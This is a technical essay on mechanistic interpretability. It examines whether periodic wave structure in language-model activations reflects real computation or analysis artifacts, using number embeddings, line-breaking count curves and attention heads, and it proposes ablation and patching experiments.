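Language models' representations of numbers contain waves whose periods clearly come from something other than the window. Zhou and others reported in 2024 that the embeddings of whole numbers contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark described how models use such waves to add.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for these waves in many more systems. They measured the strength of each frequency in the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 with a Fourier transform, which uses the same set of waves for any data. Strong peaks appeared at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures, and in classical word embeddings.

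Similarity between neighbouring numbers cannot alone produce these peaks. In a window of 1,000 numbers, a wave with a period of 10 completes 100 cycles, and at a period of 2 the values alternate from one number to the next. If similarity were the only cause, the waves would weaken steadily as their frequency rose, and waves this fast would be among the weakest. Instead, they are stronger than the frequencies on either side.

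The periods depend on the number system. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in different bases. Linear probes could perfectly read off a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance, because 16 is not the product of two smaller coprime numbers.

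But a fixed period does not show that a network computes with the wave. Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. They also replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping each number as common as before. A transformer trained on this text still had the peaks, but a probe could no longer read the last digit from its embeddings. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer, and a probe on it also did no better than chance.

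A small construction explains how this can happen. Write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The strength of the wave with period 10 depends only on A. If B is small, numbers with the same last digit form separate clusters. As B grows, the clusters spread until they overlap and no linear probe can separate them, even though the wave is just as strong. A period that stays fixed therefore counters the objection that the analysis created the wave, but the wave may still merely reflect the text.

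There is more direct evidence of use for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave the model sums of two numbers up to 100 and trained sine and cosine probes for every period from 1 to 150. The probes reliably recovered only periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A period of 100 might be suspect on its own, because the sums run up to 200 and smoothness would favour a wave that completes two cycles over that range. But smoothness would favour a period of 80 almost as much, and it would not explain a period of 2.

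Feucht and colleagues also came close to testing a different range. In questions such as which day comes three days after Friday, the intermediate sum never exceeds 21. When they used probes trained on ordinary addition to set the waves to the values for a different sum, the model tended to give the day that matched the new sum. The short periods had stayed the same even though the range of sums was about a tenth as long. Only the longer waves dropped out, which makes sense because a wave of period 50 completes less than half a cycle over such small sums. The steering worked only when they made the waves ten times as large as normal, so other features probably contribute to the answer.

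The same periods appear in single neurons, without PCA or a probe. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer whose activity rises and falls regularly as the sum increases. Each group of neurons follows one period and writes to the directions of the wave with that period. Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Two of them distinguish odd sums from even ones, and removing only these two shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The fast wave thus helps the model separate neighbouring sums, and according to the capacity argument, the faster waves in a count curve serve the same purpose.

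Models rely on these periods to different extents. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares the effect of replacing a model's whole representation of an arithmetic answer with that of replacing only the directions most closely aligned with Fourier waves. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Fourier-aligned directions recovered 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, they recovered only 23%, although they made up half of the representation's 22 dimensions. So even for numbers, a clear periodic pattern can be a minor part of what a model uses.

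### A helix that depends on the task

*From Neurons to Neutrons* is one of the few interpretability studies to check its plots for phantom oscillations. Its networks learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, and their embeddings of those numbers form a helix in PCA plots.

The first check kept only the leading components and ran the rest of the network on them. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. This shows that the components contain useful information, but phantom oscillations would give the same result, because the first components of any smooth code preserve the order of the values. The second check looked for structure that smoothness would not produce, such as the split between even and odd numbers. There is a physical reason for this split, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. The split also appears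 in the distances between embeddings, and networks with a clearer split tended to make better predictions on unseen nuclei.

The helix itself has weaker support. The study did not refit it on a shorter range of nuclei, and the case for its periodicity rests on how the plots look. In one control, however, the helix appeared when a network learned to predict binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, but not when it learned only other properties. The range of protons and neutrons was the same, so the range alone cannot explain the helix. The smoothness of binding energy might still explain it. Binding energy changes gradually from one nucleus to the next, which may lead the network to place neighbouring numbers close together.

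### Why a model's own waves could stretch

A network's own waves can lengthen with the range it learned from, so a wavelength that grows with the range is not always evidence for the sceptic. The clearest example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to zero when they reach a fixed limit called the modulus.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo n. The input to a typical neuron follows a wave of the form

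cos(2πf(a − s)/n),

where a is one of the numbers, f is a whole-number frequency and s is a shift. The period is n/f. A neuron with frequency 11 has a period of 6 when the modulus is 66, and would have a period of 12 if the modulus were 132. These networks solve the task with such waves, so the waves are part of the computation, and still their periods stretch with the range.

These waves differ from PCA's in their frequencies. PCA on a smooth code returns the slowest wave, then the next slowest, without gaps. McCracken and colleagues found that most networks use only a few frequencies, and that the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They model the choice of frequencies as random. A set such as 4, 11 and 27 cycles would be very hard to explain by smoothness.

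A line of text has no modulus, but by the capacity argument the scale of the waves could still depend on the line lengths in the training data. A network with six dimensions for the character count has to represent every length it regularly processes. Its waves together must not repeat before the end of the longest line, or two different counts would have the same representation. If training included lines twice as long, the network could double all its wavelengths, which would make its estimate of the count coarser.

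The relevant length probably does not depend on the line the model is currently reading. Haiku has a count feature that is active over roughly the same range of characters in lines of every width, which would not happen if the model represented position as a fraction of the line. The model would have to have learned this length in training, and Anthropic has not published the distribution of line widths in Haiku's training text.

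### Changing the window and the training text

An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the analyst's window and the longest training line independently. The three possible origins of a wave predict different results:

| Origin of the wave | Longer window, same model | Longer training lines, same window |
|---|---|---|
| PCA applied to smooth similarity | Wavelength grows | No change |
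| A wave scaled to the longest lines in training | No change | Wavelength grows |
| A period from the task or the text, such as 10 for decimal digits | No change | No change |

The first half needs no training. A researcher would wrap text at 300 characters, check that the model still predicts the newlines, and compute the average activation for each count. They would then apply PCA to those averages over counts 1 to 75, 1 to 150 and 1 to 300. If the window produces the waves, the third component's wavelength should be about 50, 100 and 200 characters, and T-Tech's fitted period should be about 77, 155 and 310. Wrapping at 300 also keeps the margin away from the end of the two shorter windows, so the results would show whether the margin causes the difference between 155 and 170.

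Refitting PCA somewhat favours the sceptic, because PCA chooses new axes for every window. A wave with a period of 60 characters completes only one and a quarter cycles in 75 characters, and PCA could easily blend it into an arch. In 300 characters it completes five cycles and should appear as a pair of components with five cycles each, if it is strong enough. The longest window is therefore the most informative. It would also help to measure the strength of every wavelength directly in the full averages, as Fu and colleagues did for numbers, and look for a peak that stays at the same number of characters in all three windows. A high score for a single wavelength would not be enough to show a real wave, since a smooth curve in six dimensions can match almost any slow wave.

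Number embeddings would make a good positive control. If the method works, the peaks at wavelengths of 2, 5 and 10 should stay in place when the range shrinks from 1,000 numbers to 500 or 250. A random walk would be the negative control, because all its wavelengths should scale with the range.

The second half requires several models, identical except that their training text has a maximum line width of 75, 150 or 300 characters. They could be fairly small, since Pythia 410M already predicts most newlines correctly. The researcher would then analyse the same window in each model, say counts 1 to 75, and compare both the waves and the similarity between full averages at each gap. If the network fits its code to the longest line, similarity should fall more slowly with distance in the models that saw longer lines, and any ringing should move to larger gaps. Training each model from several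 random starting points would show whether the wavelengths depend consistently on the text or vary between runs.

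## Do attention heads read the wave directions?

A wave can have a wavelength of its own and still play no part in the computation, as in number embeddings trained on shuffled text. In line-breaking, attention is the obvious place to look for something that reads the waves, because Haiku has to compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines, and it stores these two quantities at different tokens.

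### How a head compares two counts

An attention head multiplies the residual stream x at the current token by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the residual stream y at each earlier token by a matrix W_K to get a key. Apart from a constant scale, the score for a pair of tokens is

s(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y).

After the softmax, each extra unit of score multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7.

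Both matrices are fixed after training, so the head treats every count the same way. To detect that a line is nearly full, the score must be high whenever the count i is slightly below the line width k, whether k is 50 or 120. If the counts and widths each lay on a straight line through the origin, the score would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they match.

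### The boundary heads

In Haiku, newline tokens carry a second curve, which represents the width of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, as they had for character count. They used their attribution graph (a map of which features influence which) to find a "boundary head" that connects line width with character count. The strongest feature on the head's key side responded to a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the strongest feature on its query side responded to a current count of 35 to 50 characters.

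They then compared the two sets of probes before and after applying the head's matrices. In the residual stream, the probe for count i was most similar to the probe for width k when i = k, but the cosine never exceeded about 0.25. After multiplication by W_Q and W_K, the highest cosines were close to 1, and they occurred where i was slightly less than k. The head therefore attends to the newline just before the line runs out. A random head from the same layer produced almost no structure, so projecting any two curves into a head's smaller space is not enough to produce the close match.

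A single boundary head gives an ambiguous signal because its response rises and then falls as the margin approaches. The first head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum is a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values.

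This is good evidence that Haiku's heads read the count curve, but it does not show how much of the curve they read. If a head discarded every wave except the slowest, matching counts and widths could still have a cosine of 1.

### Sliding a curve along itself

The strongest argument that the waves matter comes from the offsets. One head with one offset needs only two curves of the same shape, since training could build the offset into them, but several heads with different offsets need a curve that different linear maps can slide along itself by different amounts.

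Waves allow this because the same rotation shifts every count by an offset ε. If a wave advances by an angle ω per character, its coordinates at count c are cos ωc and sin ωc, and rotating them by ωε gives cos ω(c + ε) and sin ω(c + ε). With several waves, the map rotates each pair of coordinates by its own angle. For an offset of 5 characters, the angles are 12, 24 and 36 degrees for waves that complete one, two and three cycles every 150 characters.

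For most curves, no linear map can move every count's point to the next count's point. A linear map in six dimensions has 36 adjustable numbers, while sending each of 150 counts to the next imposes 149 × 6 = 894 conditions. For this reason, linear maps generally cannot slide the curves from the particle simulation along themselves, but Gurnee and colleagues report that this is possible for Haiku's curve.

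A reader's comment on *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* had already proposed this for token positions in 2023. On a helix, looking back N tokens could be the same rotation at every position. Another reader noted that a straight line can also be shifted along itself, provided the vectors are allowed to grow. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports behaviour of this kind in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the positional part of attention depends mainly on how far apart two tokens are.

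However, other curves can slide too. Consider a parabola with coordinates c and c², plus a constant. The score

−(k − i − ε)² = −k² + 2k(i + ε) − (i + ε)²

peaks where k = i + ε, and each term is a product of something linear in the query's coordinates and something linear in the key's. A head could therefore detect any offset from a plain arch. A parabola grows without limit as the count increases, and only waves and constants can slide forever while staying within bounds. But a line of 150 characters does not go on forever.

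The sceptic's default curve also comes close, although it has only one cosine for each number of half-cycles and lacks the matching sines that an exact rotation requires. Over an open window, the other cosines can approximate much of a missing sine. With six components and a constant, they reproduce 99.9% of the mean square of the slowest sine and 61% of that of the sixth. A small offset requires only a small amount of each sine, so the slide would be approximately right, with larger errors in the fast waves. The linear-shift argument counts against the particle model as a full account of Haiku's geometry, but it does not rule out an ordinary smooth code.

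A head can also use a curve that doesn't peak at the matching value. Several early heads in GPT-2 small attend mainly to the previous token. In one of them, scores increase with position around the current token. The model blocks attention to later tokens, and the head lowers the score of any token that resembles the current one, so the previous token gets the highest score. The query points along the helix's tangent. For a single wave, this shifts the curve by a quarter cycle, so the score varies as the sine of the distance and changes fastest at zero.

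*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes another mechanism, which GPT-2 appears to use to compute distances between repeated tokens, and builds a toy version for smooth curves. These local comparisons do not require the whole curve to slide.

### What the faster waves add

Suppose a boundary head matched only the slowest wave of a 150-character cycle. At m characters from the best match, the score would be proportional to cos(2πm/150), which falls to half its peak at m = 25. Now suppose it matched three waves of equal strength. With θ = 2πm/150, the score is proportional to

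(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ) / 3,

which falls to half at about 12 characters. The faster waves cut the width of the peak by half.

A head can also sharpen its attention without fast waves, by multiplying all its scores by a larger number before the softmax. The first boundary head allows a rough estimate of how large the scores would need to be. Its output changes most around 5 and around 17 or 18 characters remaining, which suggests that its response drops to about half its peak value at 6 characters to either side. If the newline takes only a small part of the head's attention, a single slow wave would need a peak score of about 22 to produce this width, whereas three equal waves would need about 5. Larger scores also amplify any noise along the slow wave, so a head that does without fast waves is more sensitive to noise.

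Experiments on rotary position embedding (RoPE) show the same link between frequency and width. RoPE, which many current transformers use, rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, and each pair has a different frequency. *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes a one-layer, one-head transformer that learned its own frequencies on a synthetic task with an adjustable window. The head used lower frequencies when the window was wider.

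*Mind the Band* (2026) examines attention between views of a scene. With a narrow band of slow frequencies, even the fastest wave completed less than half a turn across the image. Only 53% of attention fell within one patch of the correct match, compared with 72% for wider bands. Attention still peaked near the right place because the content of the patches helped locate the match. In both cases, a designer built the rotations into the model, so the results support the arithmetic but do not show that Haiku's heads use the fast waves of its count curve.

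### Ringing in the scores

The inner products between Haiku's transformed probes also ripple. A rebound is a false match for a boundary head because it raises the newline's score at a count well away from the margin. Gurnee and colleagues say the softmax makes the model robust to these false matches.

That is plausible. With three equal waves, the score falls to −0.44 times its peak about 31 characters away and rebounds to 0.02 times its peak at about 53. If the peak score is 5, the odds of attending to the newline rather than to another token with a fixed score are about 130 times lower at the rebound than at the peak. If the rebound reached 0.35 times the peak, they would still be 26 times lower. Whether that is low enough to make the model robust to the rebound depends on the other tokens' scores and the scale of the newline's score, so it has to be measured in each head.

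The head would gain nothing from the rebound itself, but it could still read the fast waves because they narrow the peak. For an analyst, a rebound within 75 characters suggests that faster waves pass through the head's matrices, because a single wave with a 150-character cycle gives a score that falls steadily over that distance. But Gurnee and colleagues put probe vectors through the matrices, and training can give probes stronger fast waves than the activations have. Repeating the calculation with average activations would show what the head normally receives.

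### A countdown circuit in Llama

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*) avoided the problem with probes by recording real queries and keys. They first asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length that end in a given word. They then copied activations between prompts with different target lengths and found that layer 18 is the last layer where the model reads the target length from the token "-word" in a phrase such as "10-word". Three heads in that layer respond strongly to this token. One is most active early in the sentence, another becomes active in the middle, and the third is strongest at the end. Their combined output is largest just before the target length, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

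The model can also infer the target from the prompt. When a prompt contains random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at each string's closing mark and uses it to predict where the next string will end. Dunefsky and colleagues varied the length from 5 to 49 characters, subtracted the mean from the queries and the keys, and computed the cosine between them for every combination of position and length. For two of the heads, the cosines are highest roughly where position equals length. For the head that is active early, the pattern is slightly skewed, with early positions matching longer lengths.

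All three heads share one set of keys, because this model uses one key matrix for every eight query matrices, so the differences between the heads must come from the queries. The three query maps place the current position differently against the same curve of lengths, much as in the linear-shift argument. But a pure shift would give each head a constant offset across lengths, so a skewed pattern may mean that the early head also stretches the curve.

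The cosines fall away from the diagonal and then rise slightly towards the corners of the matrix. Dunefsky and colleagues interpret this as the ringing seen in Haiku. This interpretation is less certain than the alignment, because centring alone can produce a slight rise near the corners. Llama also applies RoPE to its queries and keys, and this rotation could add periodic structure. Dunefsky and colleagues do not state whether they recorded the vectors before or after it.

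There is good evidence that the circuit has a range of uses. The keys for stated sentence lengths, random strings and DNA sequences line up closely, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97 for the relation between best-matching lengths. Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. Comparing two curves is therefore probably a general method for tracking length, in at least two models. But Dunefsky and colleagues treated each curve as a whole, so their results don't show whether its faster waves contribute.

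### Removing one wave at a time

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) comes closest to the experiment that would show whether attention heads read the wave directions. It is about heads that attend to tokens at a fixed distance, a pattern that appears as diagonal lines in an attention plot. Removing the high or medium frequencies of RoPE weakened the pattern more than removing the low ones. The same procedure could work for the learned waves of a count curve.

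A researcher would need an open-weight model with known boundary heads. T-Tech's replication concentrated on the count curve and the features that track it, so the researcher would probably have to find the heads first. The researcher would then remove one wave from a head's query, leave the residual stream and all other heads unchanged, and measure the score at each distance from the best match. The predictions below are for three equal waves in a 150-character cycle and give rebounds as a share of the new peak.

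| Wave removed | Score falls to half its peak at | Highest later rebound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 characters | 0.02, at 53 characters |
| One cycle (150 characters) | 10 characters | 0.35, at 56 characters |
| Two cycles (75 characters) | 12 characters | 0.27, at 48 characters |
| Three cycles (50 characters) | 16 characters | 0.00, at 75 characters |

Only removing the fastest wave should widen the peak. Removing a slower wave leaves the peak about as narrow or makes it narrower, but strengthens false matches. A researcher who looked only for widening could wrongly conclude that the head ignores the slower waves. Real heads will weight the waves unequally, so the predictions should use the wave strengths measured in each head.

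Removing any wave also lowers the peak score, by a third in this example. Because of the softmax, a lower peak would change attention even if the shape of the score stayed the same. The researcher should therefore measure scores before the softmax, then repeat the attention measurement with the remaining waves scaled up to restore the peak. Removing random directions that carry the same amount of variance would be a further control.

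Researchers can partly answer this question from the weights alone. Because the score is linear in the query, removing a wave subtracts exactly that wave's contribution, and researchers can calculate this contribution in advance from the average queries and keys. If the head's matrices discard the fast waves, the contribution of those waves will be close to zero. If the head slides the curve, its matrices should rotate the three waves by angles in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, and a head with twice the offset should double all three angles. An ordinary smooth code could approximate these angles for the slow waves, but its error should grow with frequency.

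## Does changing the waves change what the model does?

An attention head can respond to a wave without affecting the model's output, because other heads may supply the same information or later layers may ignore the result. To test whether the output depends on the waves, researchers have to change the activations and see how the predictions change. They can remove a direction or subspace (ablation), replace part of an activation with its value on another input or in another model (patching), or train the weights until the activations take a different shape. All three kinds of experiment show that models use the count curve. So far, the experiments on line-breaking have changed all the curve's waves together.

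### Editing Haiku's count

Gurnee and colleagues took the top principal components of Haiku's average activations and set the activations to zero along these count directions at one early layer. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions. Removing the count directions had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline.

They then made a more precise edit to the "aluminum" prompt, whose last line stops after 42 characters. They replaced the activation a at the last token with

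a − μ(42) + μ(c)

for a range of counts c. This changes the average part of the activation and keeps whatever distinguishes this token from others with the same count. They edited three adjacent early layers, and also edited the token before, giving it a count six characters lower so that the two tokens stayed consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the averages was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The same two experiments worked on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining.

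Gurnee and colleagues also disturbed the count by changing only the prompt, so this result doesn't depend on an artificial edit to the activations. The string "@@" marks positions in files that record changes to code, where a model might have reason to restart its count. When the researchers inserted it without changing the length of the line, some heads that normally attend to the previous newline attended partly to "@@", and Haiku's newline prediction failed. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79, and the most disruptive often drew attention away from the previous newline.

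Patching the count from 42 to 60 shifts all three waves at once, by about 43, 86 and 130 degrees for periods of 150, 75 and 50 characters. The same patch would also move the line break if Haiku stored the count on a plain arch that its later layers read. Ablating the whole subspace is even less specific, since it removes the count however the network encodes it.

### A subspace Llama needs and one it can do without

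Todd and colleagues ran a similar ablation on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the distance in characters between the model's first predicted newline and the correct place for it, allowing for the length of the next word. The error averaged 13.5 characters over line widths up to 300 characters. For lines of 150 characters, removing the top three principal components at layer 5 raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5, while removing three random directions had no effect. Setting the three coordinates to their mean instead of zero did almost the same damage, so the damage did not come from zero being an unusual value for them.

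They also removed a different three-dimensional subspace, made up of a linear probe for the count and two probes for the sine and cosine of a single wave. The averages form a helix in this subspace too, but removing it had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters and did more harm on longer ones.

The likely reason is that probes give less weight to noisy directions. If the main axes of the curve are noisy, removing the probe directions leaves most of the curve's movement available to later layers. An experimenter who located a wave with probes alone could therefore remove the wrong directions and conclude that the model doesn't use the wave.

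### Training the model towards a helix

Todd and colleagues then changed the curve by training. They added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, to layers 0 to 5 and trained it to move the average for each count c towards the point

(cos(2πc/155), sin(2πc/155), c/155),

after rotating and scaling this ideal helix to fit the model's own averages. The training didn't score the model's predictions at all. The error still fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for an adapter trained on next-token prediction in the usual way. When the prompt included at least five earlier lines, the two adapters were within about 0.4 characters of each other.

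Several other targets also worked:

| Training target | Directions trained | Mean error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.5 |
| Ordinary next-token prediction | – | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | Count and wave probes | 7.3 |
| The count itself, by regression | Count probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle | Wave probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | Count probe | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, enlarged | Count and wave probes | 9.0 |
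| The model's own averages, enlarged | Top three principal components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | Three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from a more accurate count. Regression on the count, with no wave in the target, gave an improvement of 5.6 characters, compared with 6.2 for the helix. A helix in random directions still gave 2.9, perhaps because the early layers have to compute the count more accurately whichever directions the helix uses.

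The target also contains only one slow wave, with a period of 155 characters, so the helix makes about one turn over the counts used in training. That period comes from the rotation fit discussed earlier, which gives a similar figure for an arch. On wider lines, the trained model's activations didn't make a second turn in the three supervised dimensions. The adapter still reduced the error in 95% of the combinations of line width and number of earlier lines, and some of its largest gains were on wide lines with few earlier lines. Those gains evidently didn't require continued rotation.

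The last row of the table is better evidence that shape matters. Within the principal components, where ablation had done the most damage, the ideal helix hardly helped, but the model's own averages did. Enlarging those averages reduced the error to 7.8. Later layers may depend on details of the natural curve that the ideal helix lacks.

The helix training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, compared with 64.9% for the ordinary adapter. To isolate the effect of the improved helix, Todd and colleagues copied only its three coordinates from the trained model into the original. The error fell from 13.5 to just 12.9, whichever adapter supplied the coordinates. At the same layer, copying the 1,024 directions in which the original and the helix-trained model differed most reduced the error to 9.3.

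Todd and colleagues conclude that the training had benefits outside the helix it targeted. That seems right, but the small effect of the patch is weak evidence against the waves mattering. The patch used the probe directions, which the original model could lose with little harm on lines of up to 150 characters. Improving the signal in those directions would not help much if later layers mostly read the count elsewhere.

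### Month arithmetic

The waves had a clearer effect when Todd and colleagues trained the same model on sums of months, such as June plus four. They numbered the months from 1 and used questions whose starting month and offset added up to at most 96. The original model answered 36.3% correctly, compared with 71.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on sums up to 24 and 73.3% after training only the internal waves for the month and the offset, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20.

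These are each method's best settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%.

The controls suggest that the right waves help. The same targets in random planes gave 28.4%, worse than no training, and assigning the values to the wrong points on the circles gave 10.2%. Evenly spaced lines for the month and the offset gave 60.5%, well below the full set of waves. Training only the wave of period 2, the fastest possible for whole numbers, gave about 63%, which is most of the improvement. But training can also change much else in the model, so this result doesn't show how the untrained model uses the wave.

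Patching the wave planes again barely raised accuracy, from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 68.9% for the wave-trained adapter. These directions mostly held the sum. When Todd and colleagues replaced the contents of these directions with the average for each sum, accuracy was still 60.5%, but with the average for each offset it was only 22.2%. Cleaner waves for the two inputs had apparently led the model to compute a cleaner sum, which it stored outside the wave planes.

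### When ablation begins to matter

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break synthetic text at a fixed width. He found an abrupt change during training when an ordered, one-dimensional curve for the character count appeared. The model began to predict line breaks accurately at about the same time. Ablating the count subspace had no effect early in training, but it increasingly raised the loss and suppressed newline predictions as the curve approached its final shape.

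The timing makes it less likely that the ablation just damages the network generally. It also links the curve to the skill more closely than a single ablation after training could. But the count and any waves in it develop together, so removing the subspace still can't separate their effects. This task may need the waves less than Haiku's does, because with a fixed line width a model can learn one threshold for the count instead of comparing it with the lengths of earlier lines.

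Removing one wave at a time would help test whether fast waves provide resolution. If they do, removing a slow wave should start to matter once the model has a rough count, and removing a fast one should matter only later, as the line breaks become more precise.

### A helix over a chain of reasoning

*The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* describes a helix that tracks progress through a chain of reasoning instead of a line of text. Rufail, Huang and colleagues applied PCA and Fourier analysis to activations from Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen as the models did arithmetic tasks. The strongest wave completed exactly one revolution per chain.

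A sceptic would expect the wave to always fit the length of the chain, for the same reason that wavelengths can follow the window. Even a coordinate that rises linearly from the first step to the last has its strongest Fourier component at one cycle, with about 61% of the variance. Chain length is a problem for other measurements too. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that longer generations mechanically change the statistics of a model's path through activation space. Differences related to problem difficulty remained after they corrected for length, but comparisons without that correction were misleading.

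The interventions therefore matter more than the single revolution. When Rufail and colleagues replaced the natural curve with an artificial helix that advanced at constant speed, the models' reasoning collapsed. They attribute this to the same directions also carrying numerical content. If they are right, the experiment removed information about the problem along with the natural shape, so the collapse doesn't show that the models need that shape to reason.

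Ablating the heads that contributed most to the wave made the outputs considerably longer. Rufail and colleagues also moved the activations along the helix at different speeds, which let them control output length. Accuracy was highest at 0.85 times the normal speed. These results are good evidence that the models use some signal of progress to decide when to finish. But a signal that moved along a straight line or an arch could serve the same purpose, and changing its speed would have a similar effect.

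### How much one wave contributes

Removing one wave does much less damage than removing the whole subspace. For example, a closed curve of 150 counts might have waves that complete one, two and three cycles and account for 57%, 31% and 12% of the variance, roughly the proportions of the three slowest waves in the Gaussian code discussed earlier.

When the count increases by one, a wave with k cycles turns by k × 2.4 degrees. For such small angles, its contribution to the squared distance between neighbours is proportional to k² times its share of the variance. The three contributions are

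1 × 57 + 4 × 31 + 9 × 12 = 57 + 124 + 108 = 289.

The third wave accounts for only 12% of the variance but about 37% (108/289) of the squared separation. Removing it reduces the separation by about 21%, since √(181/289) ≈ 0.79.

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the typical error in the count grows in inverse proportion to the separation between neighbours. For a network that starts with an error of five characters, this gives:

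| Wave removed | Share of variance | Share of squared separation | Cut in separation | New local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 57% | 20% | 10% | 5.6 characters |
| Two cycles | 31% | 43% | 24% | 6.6 characters |
| Three cycles | 12% | 37% | 21% | 6.3 characters |

Without the slowest wave, the activations for counts 75 characters apart are only as far from each other as those for counts about 12 apart, so the network should occasionally be wrong by half a line. Losing the fastest wave should instead cause many small errors.

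An increase from 5 to 6.3 characters would be easy to miss in the average loss on newlines, because at many line breaks the next word clearly doesn't fit. A better measure is the probability of a newline as a function of how many characters would remain after the next word. This probability should change steeply where that number is near zero, and removing a fast wave should make the change more gradual.

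### Removing and replacing single waves

An experiment on an open-weight model could fit the average activations with sines and cosines of several wavelengths. Each wavelength gives two directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, and subtracting every activation's projection onto the plane they span removes that wave. If the range of counts doesn't wrap around, directions for different wavelengths can overlap, so the experimenter would have to check that the other waves were still intact.

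Removing random directions from the whole residual stream is too weak a control, since it rarely affects the count. A better control would remove another plane inside the count subspace, chosen to reduce the separation between neighbours by the same amount.

The other missing experiment would replace the curve with a smoother one whose vectors have the same length (norm). In the worked example, this could mean dropping the third wave and enlarging the other two by about 7%. Neighbours would still be about 16% closer together, so any damage could come from the lost spacing as well as the lost wave. A curve with 37% of its variance in the first wave and 63% in the second would keep both the length and the spacing the same, since 37 + 4 × 63 = 289.

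For a fair comparison, the experimenter should also write the model's own average for the correct count into the subspace. Both the original and the replacement curve would then lack the natural noise and any other information stored there. If writing in the original averages alone ruined the predictions, as the artificial helix did in the reasoning experiment, the replacement's shape would not be the cause.

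The three accounts of the waves lead to different expectations:

- If the waves come from the analysis, the third wave is one slice of a smooth code. Removing it should do no more harm than another cut that brings neighbours equally close, and the curve with equal length and spacing should work about as well as the original.
- If the network stores the count in the waves, removing a fast wave should cause small errors and removing a slow one should cause rare, large errors. The curve with equal spacing should restore only part of the performance if attention heads match each wave separately.
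- If the waves are inherited from text, some may have no effect on line breaks, however much they separate neighbouring counts. Removing a wave could also affect predictions unrelated to newlines, because other words may share it.

A loss of accuracy after removing a wave would therefore not refute the sceptic by itself, since a network that uses a smooth code can also lose accuracy when part of that code is removed. Comparing the wave's removal with equally damaging cuts distinguishes between the accounts.

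### Misleading results

Ablation may create an activation that the model never produces on real text, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. In the worked example, removing the third wave moves each activation about as far as five neighbouring steps along the curve. This displacement is similar in size to the network's normal error, but in a different direction. Moving activations the same distance in random directions within the subspace would show how much damage a displacement of that size does on its own.

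Partial patches can cause the same problem. Todd and colleagues copied activations from their helix-trained model into the original at layer 5. Copying only the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised the line-breaking error from 13.5 to 16.1 characters, while copying the complete activation reduced it to 7.3. The partial patch combined incompatible parts of the two models, so the higher error cannot show that those directions are useless.

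Successful patches can also mislead, because they may change the output through a path the model does not normally use. Todd and colleagues cite a warning about this by Makelov and others (2023). Suppose that the count varies along a direction that later layers do not use, while another direction affects newlines but never varies with the count. A patch along a mixture of the two can turn a difference in the first direction into a change in the second, and so move the line break. Wu and others have published a reply to this argument. Directions taken from the average activations are fairly safe from the problem because they exclude any direction that does not vary with the count. Directions found by training are more exposed to it.

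A wave may also share its directions with unrelated information. Gurnee and colleagues warn that one cannot generally assume a subspace contains only the features an analyst found in it. They consider this less of a concern for the character count, which is active at nearly every token and so leaves less room for other features. Their ablation had little effect on other tokens, which supports this view for the subspace as a whole, but each wave would need the same check.

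Finally, later layers can compensate for an ablation. Haiku's layer 1 heads use both token lengths and the estimate from layer 0, so they could partly rebuild a wave removed before layer 1. An experimenter could test for this by removing the wave again after every layer up to the boundary heads, or by fixing the later counting heads' outputs at their original values minus that wave. If the line breaks still did not change, compensation by those heads could not be the reason.
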